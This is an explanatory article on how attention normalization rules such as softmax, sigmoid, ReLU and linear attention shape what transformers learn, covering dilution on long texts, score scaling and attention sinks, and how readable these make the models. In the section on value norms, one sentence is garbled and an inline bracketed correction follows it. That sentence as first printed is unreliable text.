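# How attention normalization affects what language models learn and how readable they are

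## How attention turns scores into weights, and what it means to read them

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, the neural network design behind almost all large language models. At each word of a text, an attention layer computes a relevance score for every earlier word, turns the scores into weights, and adds up information from the earlier words in proportion to their weights. Attention normalization is the step that turns scores into weights. The usual rule, softmax, makes the weights sum to one. Researchers have proposed many others, including rules that weigh each word independently, allow weights of exactly zero, or let a model compress the whole preceding text into a fixed-size memory.

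The rules that turn attention scores into weights differ in speed and in how stably models train with them. They may also affect what a model learns easily and how easily a person can later work out what the trained model computes. Working this out is the task of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations.

### From text to scores

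A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be one token when it follows a space and two, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't. The model turns each token into a vector, and every layer then adds to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

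Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Attention heads, many of which run in parallel in each attention layer, carry information from one position to another. Because every component only adds to the stream, the stream's final state is the original token vector plus a sum of contributions, which researchers can examine individually. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this additive flow among the main reasons transformers suit such analysis.

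A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The attention score of an earlier token is the dot product of the current position's query with that token's key, usually divided by the square root of their dimension. The value is the information that the head can carry over. If sᵢⱼ is the score that position i computes for token j, the head's output at position i is

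oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with (wᵢ₁, …, wᵢᵢ) = N(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢᵢ)

where j runs over the earlier tokens and the current one, vⱼ is the value vector of token j, wᵢⱼ is its attention weight, and N is the normalization rule. A further matrix then maps the output back into the residual stream. (Layer normalization, despite its name, is something else: it rescales activations.) Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values and the output matrix determine what it takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the two separately.

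### The same scores under different rules

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, with scores 2, 0 and −1. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), which gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Sigmoid attention applies 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) to each score separately, which gives about 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27. ReLU attention keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero, so the weights are 2, 0 and 0.

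All three rules give the first token the highest weight, but the weights mean different things. The softmax weight of 0.84 is a share of a fixed total, so it falls if another token's score rises. The sigmoid weight of 0.88 depends only on the first token's own score, so it is not a share of a fixed total, and the three sigmoid weights add up to 1.65.

Suppose that nothing in the context is relevant and all three scores are −4. Softmax still gives each token a weight of one third, because its weights depend only on the differences between scores. Three scores of 0 or three of 4 would give the same result. Sigmoid gives each token about 0.02, and ReLU gives zero. A ReLU head can therefore abstain, meaning it outputs nothing, whenever all its scores are negative, and a sigmoid head can come close. A softmax head cannot abstain through its weights, and trained models often put the unwanted weight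 on an attention sink, usually the first token.

Without the sum-to-one constraint, the total attention weight can grow with the length of the input. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) points out that ReLU attention therefore cannot naturally compute an average. Repeating the input doubles the output, while an average would stay the same. Sigmoid attention has the same problem. A thousand tokens with a weight of 0.018 each have a total weight of 18. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) address this by adding a bias of −log n to every score, where n is the sequence length. This reduces the total for those thousand tokens to about 0.02. In the three-token example, the bias would change the sigmoid weights to 0.71, 0.25 and 0.11. The version of ReLU attention that Fesser, Jacobs and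 colleagues (2026) describe in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* divides the weights by n instead.

Other rules combine these properties differently. Sparsemax takes the scores and finds the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 0 and −1 get weights of 1, 0 and 0, but three scores of −4 get a third each, so a rule can produce exact zeros without allowing abstention. Entmax is a family of rules that runs from softmax to sparsemax. Softpick, which Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026) analyze in *Underscoring the Problem*, subtracts one from the exponential of each score, divides each result by the sum of their absolute values, and sets negative weights to zero. It gives 0.91, 0 and 0 in the first example and three zeros in the second. Clipped softmax stretches the softmax weights to a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above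 1 to 1.

| Rule | Must weights sum to one? | Do exact zeros occur? | Does it factor into linear time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | No | No |
| Sparsemax, entmax | Yes | Yes (except at entmax's softmax end) | No |
| Clipped softmax | No | Yes | No |
| Softpick | No | Yes | No |
| Sigmoid | No | No | No |
| ReLU | No | Yes | No |
| Linear attention (original form) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Polynomial | No | Only where the score itself is zero | Yes |

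The last column concerns cost. Under most of these rules the model has to compute a score for every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, avoided this by choosing scores of the form φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a fixed function that acts on the query and the key separately. The sum over tokens then rearranges:

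Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀ (Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼᵀ)

The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so the model can keep it as a running total, called the recurrent state, and computation grows only linearly with the length of the text. In the original version, φ always produces positive numbers and a second running total supplies the denominator, so the weights are still positive and sum to one.

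This trick doesn't work for softmax, because a φ that reproduced the exponential exactly would need infinitely many components. It does work for a squared score, where queries of dimension D require a φ with D² components. Katharopoulos and colleagues calculate that the method then saves computation once the text is longer than D² tokens, or about 4,000 for a head of dimension 64. Sigmoid attention takes as many arithmetic operations as softmax by Ramapuram and colleagues' count, and the speed-up they report comes from a better fit with the hardware.

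### When a large weight contributes little

Attention weights alone don't show how much each token contributes to the output, although they are easy to plot and inspect as a grid of tokens against tokens. A token's contribution is its weight times its value vector, so the size of the contribution is the weight times the vector's length, or norm. Suppose the three tokens with softmax weights 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 have value vectors with norms of 0.1, 2 and 2. Their contributions then have sizes of about 0.08, 0.23 and 0.08, so the token with 84 percent of the weight contributes no more than the token with 4 percent.

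Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this in BERT, an early transformer from Google with 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and measured each contribution after the output matrix. Earlier work had reported very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a paragraph in BERT's input. They saw the same large weights, but the token's contributions were small because the heads that weighted it most tended to give it the shortest vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators but only −0.06 for ordinary words, so the weights are most misleading for a few special tokens and punctuation marks.

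The norms also carry information that the weights lack. In BERT, rarer words have longer vectors. Rarity has a rank correlation of 0.75 with norm but only 0.06 with weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations are 0.69 and 0.28, a smaller but still clear gap. Someone who looked only at the weights would largely miss that BERT discounts common words.

Two heads with the same attention pattern can have different effects. In a large image model, Fesser and colleagues found that some heads concentrate on a token whose value vector has less than a fifth of the usual norm, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. Other heads concentrate just as strongly on a token with an ordinary value vector, and these send the same information to the whole image.

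Elhage and colleagues plot attention patterns with the value norms multiplied in, and that seems to me-free a correction worth making by default.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "Elhage and colleagues plot attention patterns with the value norms multiplied in, which corrects for this."]

Even the corrected pattern does not show whether large contributions cancel each other, as vectors can, or whether later layers use the head's output.

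### Interventions, circuits and features

A causal intervention replaces an activation inside the model and measures how the output changes. The simplest kind, zero ablation, sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a dataset, which is less likely to push the model into a state that never arises in normal use. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a great deal. A null result from ablating one head, by either method, is therefore weak evidence that the head does not matter.

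Interventions help researchers find circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them that account for a model's behavior on some task. The best-known circuit performs induction, which means it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

The circuit needs two heads in different layers. At the first "sat", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, "cat", and records it in the residual stream. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches records of a preceding "cat". The key at "sat" contains this record, so "sat" gets a high score and the head copies it into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues observed that if the current token has not occurred earlier, the later head puts its weight on the first token in the context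 and does nothing. When there is a match, the later head's attention pattern correctly shows the link from "cat" to "sat", but it does not show the earlier head that the match depends on.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested induction heads by zeroing all of them in three Qwen2.5 models and having the models predict repeating patterns of random tokens. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of other heads made little difference in any of the models. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for predicting repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes the broader hypothesis that they account for most of a model's ability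 to learn from its context. The evidence for that hypothesis is causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

Heads are not always the right unit of analysis, and single neurons seldom are, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To separate these concepts, researchers train a small additional network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates an activation vector h as Dz, where D holds many more directions than h has dimensions and z has only a few nonzero entries. Each direction is a candidate feature that ideally represents one concept. Anthropic's index of its interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists applications to a one-layer transformer in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, in 2024. Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs have also recovered features that match induction. However, Barez and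 colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role, so researchers need to test these by intervention too.

### Four measures of legibility

A mechanism can be easy to read in one respect and hard in another. Four measures are worth keeping apart:

- Visible weights: the layer computes an explicit weight for each pair of tokens, and a person can plot the weights and find a pattern in them. Linear attention that runs on a recurrent state never forms these weights, although one can recover them from the queries and keys.
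- Faithful weights: the weights predict the results of interventions. Removing what they mark as important changes the output a lot, and removing what they mark as unimportant changes it little. Kadem and Zheng, looking back on a dispute over attention as explanation, distinguish this from plausibility, which is only agreement with human intuition.
- Small circuits: few components and connections are enough to reproduce a behavior. Comparisons between models are fair only at similar levels of performance.
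- Tools that work on the architecture: ablation, sparse autoencoders and similar methods, which researchers developed mostly on softmax transformers, still give correct answers. Zeroing a head's output makes sense under any rule. Reading a weight as a percentage makes sense only under the sum-to-one constraint.

High marks on all four would still leave much of a model unexplained, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

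The designers of normalization rules have mostly had goals other than legibility. Ramapuram and colleagues made the attention computation 17 percent faster at inference. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. Softpick's designers wanted to remove the extreme activations that make it hard to run models at low numerical precision. Does a rule chosen for speed or training quality change any of the four measures?

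Some effects of the normalization rule follow from its formula. ReLU produces exact zeros whatever the model learns, and a sigmoid weight depends on one score, while a softmax weight depends on all of them. Other effects have to be measured, because the rule also affects which mechanisms training produces. Training choices can change circuit size. Barez and colleagues describe transformers with most of their parameters set to zero, which have much smaller circuits for a given task but are less capable. However, researchers built those models to be readable. To find out whether a rule chosen for speed has a comparable effect, and in which direction, researchers have to compare models that differ as little as possible apart from the rule.

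## What softmax attention learns easily and where it fails

The exponential in softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. A token that scores 5 higher than another gets 148 times the weight, and one that scores 10 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. A head can therefore come close to selecting a single token, although the other weights never reach zero. Softmax then divides by the total, which makes averaging easy. If a head gives all n tokens the same score, each gets a weight of 1/n, and the output is the average of the value vectors for any n.

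In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao and Spratling (2025) trained GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model, with exponentiation and division together, with each alone and with neither. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 3.41 with neither, 3.33 with division only, 3.25 with exponentiation only and 3.19 with both. Exponentiation alone therefore helped twice as much as division alone at the training length of 1,024 tokens. They nevertheless conclude that division is the essential part, and the evidence for this comes from longer texts. At 2,048 tokens, a sigmoid model with a bias that adjusts for length had a loss of 6.58. Dividing its attention weights by their total lowered the loss to 4.35, close to softmax's 4.17.

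### Proportions without counts

Softmax attention takes a weighted average, and an average does not show how many items went into it. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) treats a softmax layer as a function of which tokens occur in the prompt and in what proportions. This description is exact for a layer without position information or the mask that hides later tokens.

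Suppose a head attends equally to every letter of "aab", and the value is 1 for "a" and 0 for "b". The output is 2/3, the same as for "aabaab". It is easy to determine from the output whether a text has more a's than b's, by checking whether it exceeds one half. But the output does not determine the number of a's, which is two in the first text and four in the second.

A reference token solves this. If a start marker occurs exactly once, a second channel of the value vector can be 1 for the marker and 0 for every other token. For the marker plus "aab", the channel for a's averages 2/4 and the marker channel averages 1/4, so their ratio is 2, the number of a's. For the marker plus "aabaab", the averages are 4/7 and 1/7, and the ratio is 4. A later MLP still has to compute the ratio, and the marker's share shrinks as the text grows, so larger counts need more precision. A position signal that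 encodes how many tokens came before can replace the marker. ReLU attention, which has no sum-to-one constraint, can count without either.

### Dilution

Division by the total also limits how much weight one token can get in a long text. Let D be the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. If the highest score is s, that token contributes eˢ to the total, and each of the other n − 1 tokens contributes at least eˢ⁻ᴰ. Dividing through by eˢ⁻ᴰ gives

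largest weight ≤ eᴰ / (eᴰ + n − 1)

With D = 10, the bound is 0.96 for 1,000 tokens, 0.18 for 100,000 and 0.02 for a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that one relevant token needs a score about ln n higher than the rest to receive half the weight. That gap is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million.

A model could avoid dilution if its scores grew with the length of the text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that scores in a standard transformer can't grow without limit. If the input vectors come from a finite set, every layer maps a bounded region to a bounded region, so D is bounded and every weight falls toward zero as the text gets longer. The proof does not cover position signals that grow without limit.

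Dilution limits typical attention heads at much shorter contexts than the sharpest heads, which have a larger D. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, D averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In the 7-billion model, the average was 5.82 and the maximum 32.74. By the bound above, a head with a D of 5.69 can give at most 7 percent of its weight to any one token at 4,000 tokens, while a head with a D of 14.78 could still give up to 72 percent at a million.

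*AdaRoPE* (2026) found a similar divide in Llama-3-8B. One head in the first layer spreads its weight over a few hundred tokens, a number that grows roughly in proportion to context length. A head near the end of the network stays on one or two tokens at every length tested. Attention sinks make dilution worse because the useful tokens share whatever weight the sink leaves. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that losing half the weight hurts more at a million tokens than at 4,000.

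An attention head's function can depend on the length of the text, which matters for interpretability. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of that size, the head concentrated its weight on the largest item. As they repeatedly doubled the set size, the weights spread out toward uniform. Describing the head as selecting the maximum would therefore be correct for short inputs but wrong for long ones. Researchers usually identify circuits such as induction on short prompts, so their descriptions of these circuits may also fail on long ones.

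Dilution does not explain every failure on long texts. Gao and Spratling hid a passkey in irrelevant text and asked their softmax model to retrieve it. Accuracy was 64 percent at the training length of about 1,000 tokens and zero at 1,500. If the added tokens have scores similar to those of the existing ones, making the text 50 percent longer reduces any weight by at most a third. That reduction seems too small to explain the fall to zero. A more likely cause is that the longer text used positions the model had not seen in training.

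### Scaling scores with length

The required lead grows like ln n, so one remedy is to multiply the scores by something that grows at the same rate. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies them by s ln n, where each head learns its own s. The highest-scoring token's weight then approaches one as the text grows if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1/s. If all scores lie within 1/s of each other, every weight still goes to zero, so the head can still average over many tokens.

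For example, a token whose score is 10 higher than all the others gets a weight of 0.96 at 1,024 tokens and 0.18 at 100,000. Multiplying the scores by log 100,000 / log 1,024 raises the lead to 16.6 and the weight at 100,000 tokens to 0.99.

Nakanishi found the logarithmic rule by training a 162-million-parameter model with a learnable multiplier for each context length. The learned multipliers followed a logarithmic curve. Models with the new rule had slightly lower training loss, by about 0.008. They also kept their loss low on texts up to about ten times the training length, where the standard model's loss rose noticeably. For these tests he changed the position encoding of every model without retraining, and the standard model performed poorly after that change even on short texts, so part of the new rule's advantage may be robustness to the changed encoding.

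Too large a multiplier is also harmful. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified layer in which every pair of different tokens has the same similarity ρ, and the scores are multiplied by γ log n. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), the weights become uniform as n grows, and without a residual stream all tokens collapse to a single direction in one step. If γ is above that threshold, each token attends only to itself and the layer does nothing. The layer therefore mixes tokens usefully only when γ is near the threshold.

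Other theories give other rates, including the square root of log n. YaRN, a popular method for extending context, in effect uses (log n)². *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) explains why these rates differ. For a given query, let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the highest. The multiplier must be on the order of the largest value of log N(t) / t. If all the competing scores stay a fixed distance below the highest, the multiplier grows like log n. It grows faster if they get closer to the highest score as the text gets longer, and more slowly if they fall further behind.

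Their measurements gave different rates for different models. Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best beyond its training length with log n raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch with free multipliers, as in Nakanishi's experiment, the best fit was a power of 0.4 to 0.5. (Nakanishi's curve included an additive constant and theirs did not, which may explain some of the difference.) There is good evidence that scores should grow with length, but only weak evidence for any particular formula. *AdaRoPE* argues against using a single formula for all heads, because heads that average need different treatment from heads that select.

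How sharply a head can attend also depends on its dimension, d. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) gives each token a random signature of d entries, each +1 or −1. The dot product of a query and a key is about d when they match and of the order of √d when they don't. After the usual division by √d, the match leads by an amount proportional to √d, which is at least √d / 2 in Adler's proof. A matching token among n tokens therefore gets at least half the weight once √d / 2 reaches ln n, or d = 4(ln n)². This is about 190 dimensions at 1,000 tokens and 530 at 100,000. The exact numbers depend on the construction, but the required dimension grows with the square of ln n as long as the entries of queries and keys keep a fixed size. A model can also get the lead from larger entries, and Veličković and colleagues show that sharp attention requires large query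 and key matrices or large inputs to them.

### Finding one informative token

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies single-location regression, a task whose known best solution makes it easier to see what softmax gains over other rules. The input is a list of L random vectors, and the answer is the component of one of them along a hidden direction v. A second hidden direction, k, identifies which vector is relevant. In one version of the task, the relevant vector is shifted along k, and in another, it is the vector with the largest component along k. A model with one attention head has to learn both directions.

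The best possible prediction is an average of the candidate answers, each weighted by the probability that its vector is the relevant one. In both versions, the ratio of these probabilities for two vectors is the exponential of a constant times the difference between their components along k. Softmax weights have the same form, so a softmax head that learns the two directions reaches the lowest possible error.

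Duranthon and colleagues compared three other rules:

- The linear rule uses one plus the score as the weight.
- A sigmoid-shaped rule (the error function) treats each token separately.
- The softplus rule replaces the exponential with log(1 + eˢ), which grows only linearly for large scores s, and divides by the total.

All three fall short of softmax. When the relevant vector is the one with the largest component, softmax has zero error at any length L, while the linear rule's error approaches 1 as L grows, which is no better than always guessing zero. This happens because the largest of 1,000 random components is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a linear rule gives that vector a weight of about 4, against 999 others with weights around 1.

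The task also isolates the benefit of dividing by the total. When nothing indicates which vector is relevant and L is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the best a head can do is weight each vector by 1/L. Softmax does this automatically and has an error of 0.39, while the linear rule has to use the same weight at every length and has an error of 0.50. If L is always 2, both errors are 0.50. In the numerical comparisons, variable length also hurt the sigmoid-shaped rule but not softplus.

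The perfect score depends on the task matching the rule, since Duranthon and colleagues prove it only for data in which the probabilities are exponential in the scores. The linear rule's failure at selection is more general, because any task with one relevant item among many requires weights that differ by large factors. Large models show a similar gap in a comparison by Shen and colleagues (2024), which Duranthon and colleagues reproduce. Across models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, linear-attention and state-space models matched softmax on general language tasks but consistently lagged on retrieval. The fixed-size state in which these models store the past may also contribute to that gap, since *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) notes that the state must grow with the text to recover arbitrary tokens.

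### Combining many examples

Linear attention did better than softmax on in-context linear regression. In this task, each prompt contains examples (x, y) with y = w·x, where the vector w is new for every prompt, and the model must predict y for a new x. Boursier and Boyer trained single-layer models on five-dimensional inputs with some noise in y. Linear attention had a lower error at every prompt length they report, although the gap narrowed as prompts got longer and both approached the noise level.

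The linear rule in this study weights each example by its score divided by L, so weights can be negative. With a suitable choice of matrices, its prediction is the average of yᵢ(xᵢ·x) over the examples, which approaches w·x if the components of the inputs are independent with variance one. An example that points directly away from x is as informative as one that points toward it, because its y and its weight both have the opposite sign. Softmax gives such an example a small positive weight. To imitate the linear rule, softmax has to keep its scores near zero, where the exponential is almost a straight line, and magnify the small differences in weight with large value vectors. This probably explains why softmax does worse on short prompts.

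The difference between softmax and linear attention disappears on long prompts. Suppose the tokens are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance Γ, and the head gives each token z the score u·z. Softmax weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its score. Multiplying the normal density by this exponential and renormalizing gives another normal density with the same covariance and mean m + Γu. With infinitely many tokens, the softmax average is therefore m + Γu, which is linear in the query because u is. If m is zero, linear attention has the same limit. Boursier and Boyer prove that the outputs and the training gradients also converge, so softmax trained on long enough prompts does about as well as linear attention.

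The equivalence is consistent with the single-location result because it assumes that the query and key matrices stay fixed as the prompt grows. The influence of any single token then vanishes, as expected from dilution. Selecting one token from a longer list requires larger scores, which take the model out of the linear regime. The equivalence also assumes that tokens are independent and normally distributed, and neither holds for text.

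A head needs very unequal weights to find one relevant token, but moderate weights, preferably both positive and negative, to pool evidence from many examples. Negative weights seem to be of little use for ordinary text. When Gao and Spratling subtracted the mean from the softmax weights, so that some became negative, their model's loss rose slightly, from 3.191 to 3.201.

### Hard attention as a model of softmax

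Computer scientists who study what transformers can compute in principle often replace softmax with hard attention, which is easier to analyze. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) surveys two kinds. Unique hard attention puts all weight on the highest-scoring token, or the leftmost one in a tie. Average hard attention divides the weight equally among all tokens that share the highest score.

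Two test problems separate what softmax attention learns easily from where it fails. In MAJORITY, the task is to decide whether a string has more a's than b's, and in PARITY, whether the number of a's is even.

| Rule | What it can compute | MAJORITY | PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Only problems in AC⁰ (circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size) | No | No |
| Average hard | Only problems in TC⁰ (AC⁰ plus gates that take a majority vote) | Yes | Yes, with position signals |
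| Softmax | Exact range unknown | Yes | Yes, with position signals |

Unique hard attention is still fairly powerful. If each position attends only to earlier ones and there are no other position signals, unique hard attention recognizes exactly the languages that first-order logic can define. With position signals, it can also recognize palindromes. It fails at MAJORITY because it cannot average.

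Results that use only uniform attention carry over exactly to softmax because equal scores produce equal weights under both rules. Lin and Barcelo regard this as the most promising link. This link covers a logic whose formulas add and compare counts of earlier positions, which is enough to compute MAJORITY and check that parentheses match.

Results that require hard attention to select a position carry over only approximately to softmax attention. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), if the highest of n scores leads the rest by a gap g, the hard and soft weights differ by at most 2n·e⁻ᵍ in total. To keep this bound small as n grows, the gap must grow like log n. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) uses the same idea in its proofs, scaling the queries by a factor of order log n. Later layers can correct the remaining error. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical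 Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) shows that if the value vectors contain only 1, 0 and −1, putting more than two thirds of the weight on the target is enough to recover the exact answer.

The dilution bound implies that a head with the average score range measured in the smaller Gemma model can reach an attention weight of two thirds only in texts shorter than about 150 tokens. The head with the widest range could still do so in texts more than a million tokens long. Hard attention is therefore a reasonable idealization of a model's sharpest heads but a poor one of its typical heads on long texts.

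A transformer can be hard to train on a problem even when it can represent the solution. Softmax transformers can represent PARITY, but Lin and Barcelo report that it is extremely difficult to train one to solve it accurately. Recent work attributes this difficulty to the fact that changing any single letter of the input changes the answer. MAJORITY is easy to train, and few of its input strings are balanced closely enough for one letter to change the answer. Lin and Barcelo also describe a theorem by Huang and colleagues, supported by experiments, on when models trained on short strings succeed on longer ones. The theorem covers problems that the counting logic can express, which include MAJORITY but not PARITY.

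## Attention sinks: why softmax heads put weight on the first token

A softmax head's weights always sum to 1, so the head cannot use them to switch itself off. Much of the weight goes instead to an attention sink, usually the first token, which is often a special start token that carries no information about the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that 78 percent of the 16,128 heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B give the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average.

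Researchers described similar patterns in 2019 under names such as "null attention". The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, which Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues published in 2023. They wanted models to run on very long streams of text while storing only the keys and values of recent tokens. Quality collapsed as soon as the first tokens were no longer stored. Keeping the first few tokens as well made generation stable far beyond the training length.

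Softmax weights sum to one, so if the first token holds 0.9 of a head's weight, removing it makes every other weight ten times as large. A head that wrote almost nothing to the residual stream then writes ten times as much. Xiao and colleagues conjectured that models put attention they don't need on the first tokens.

The first token is convenient for this purpose because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its vector in each layer is the same whatever text follows.

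### Two heads that switch on and off

Barbero and colleagues examined one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the start token. In the example they plot, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore acts like an if-else statement, adding a large vector to the residual stream after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

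Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that one head in Llama 2 7B (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero) is active on code from GitHub, meaning that it adds a lot to the residual stream, and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it adds very little. Its attention pattern is varied on code but concentrates on the first token on prose. Someone who studied this head only on Wikipedia could conclude that it has no function.

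Guo and colleagues reproduced this behavior in a one-layer transformer with a single head, trained on sequences drawn from a set of 64 characters. After most characters, the next one follows the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text. After three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h". The trained head attends to the preceding character at the triggers and to the start token everywhere else.

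They then zeroed each component in turn. Without the attention head, copying became worse than chance, but predictions after ordinary characters did not change. Without the MLP, predictions after ordinary characters fell to nearly chance, while copying stayed well above chance. These results support the interpretation of the attention map by confirming that, in this model, the head does nothing useful where it attends to the start token.

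### How training produces a sink

The small model also shows how a sink develops. After an ordinary character, the MLP already predicts well, so anything the head adds makes the prediction worse. Softmax can lower the weight on all the other characters only if the start token's score rises relative to theirs. Once the start token has most of the weight, any content in its value vector enters the residual stream at every ordinary position, so training shrinks that vector. As the vector shrinks, moving more weight to the start token does less harm. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

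For a simplified version of the model, they prove that the start token's score α keeps growing after the predictions are already good. The force on α weakens in proportion to e^(−2α), and the solution of

dα/dt = c · e^(−2α)

grows like ½ log t, where t is training time. The sink therefore keeps getting stronger, but ever more slowly. The theory does not fully explain why sinks form, because it also has stable solutions in which α is small. Training nevertheless tended to end with a large α.

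Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with the training history of OLMo-7B, an open language model. As predicted, the first token's value vector shrank, and the other tokens' scores for it became nearly identical. The evidence for logarithmic growth was inconclusive. When they replaced softmax with ReLU in the small model, the model learned the task just as well and no sink formed.

### What affects sinks in pretraining

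Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained a series of small Llama-style models and varied the training setup and the architecture. Their standard model had about 60 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings, and trained on 5 billion tokens. They measured the sink rate, which is the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. It was 18 percent in the standard model. (The threshold matters when comparing studies. Gu and colleagues report a rate of 99 percent for Llama 3 8B, while Barbero and colleagues, with a threshold of 0.8, report 46 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.)

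Sinks were robust to most changes in architecture. They formed with six different treatments of position, including no position signal, and with layer normalization either before or after each block. The training setup had more influence. Low learning rates weakened sinks, and sinks disappeared when there was too little training data. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the sink rate to 41 percent at a moderate strength. At a very high strength, sinks vanished, but the model also became much worse at predicting text.

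The sink can also move. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the sink stayed on the first token and the rate rose to 27 percent. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink mostly moved to the second. It also moved when they put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every sequence, this time to the fixed token. All of these tokens carry little or no information about the text.

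In another experiment, each head got an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. Seventy-three percent of heads then had their sink on this key and none had it on the first token, with no loss of quality. When the extra key instead came with a long, fixed value vector, the sink returned to the first token. A sink therefore has to be a place where weight does no harm. (The sink logits in some recent models work on the same principle.)

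To find out whether the sum-to-one constraint is responsible, Gu and colleagues changed the normalization rule itself:

| How a score becomes a weight | Divided by the total? | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one (a smooth, positive function) | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |
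| Linear attention, with ELU plus one on queries and keys | Yes | 53.7% | 4.19 |
| Raw score, which can be negative | No | 0.0% | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid models are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the division. The model with the division had more sinks than the softmax model, while the one without it had almost none. Sinks can therefore form without the exponential, but the division makes a large difference to how often they appear. Smaller weights don't explain the low rates, because Gu and colleagues divided each head's weights by their total before applying the threshold for every model.

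The result held in models with 1 billion parameters. The sink rate was 45 percent with softmax and 2.5 percent with sigmoid attention without division. The sigmoid model's loss was 3.10, slightly higher than the softmax model's 3.07.

### A task that forces a sink

These experiments show that softmax models form sinks, but not whether the models need them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, by Yuval Ran-Milo, proves that a softmax model cannot solve one simple task without forming a sink.

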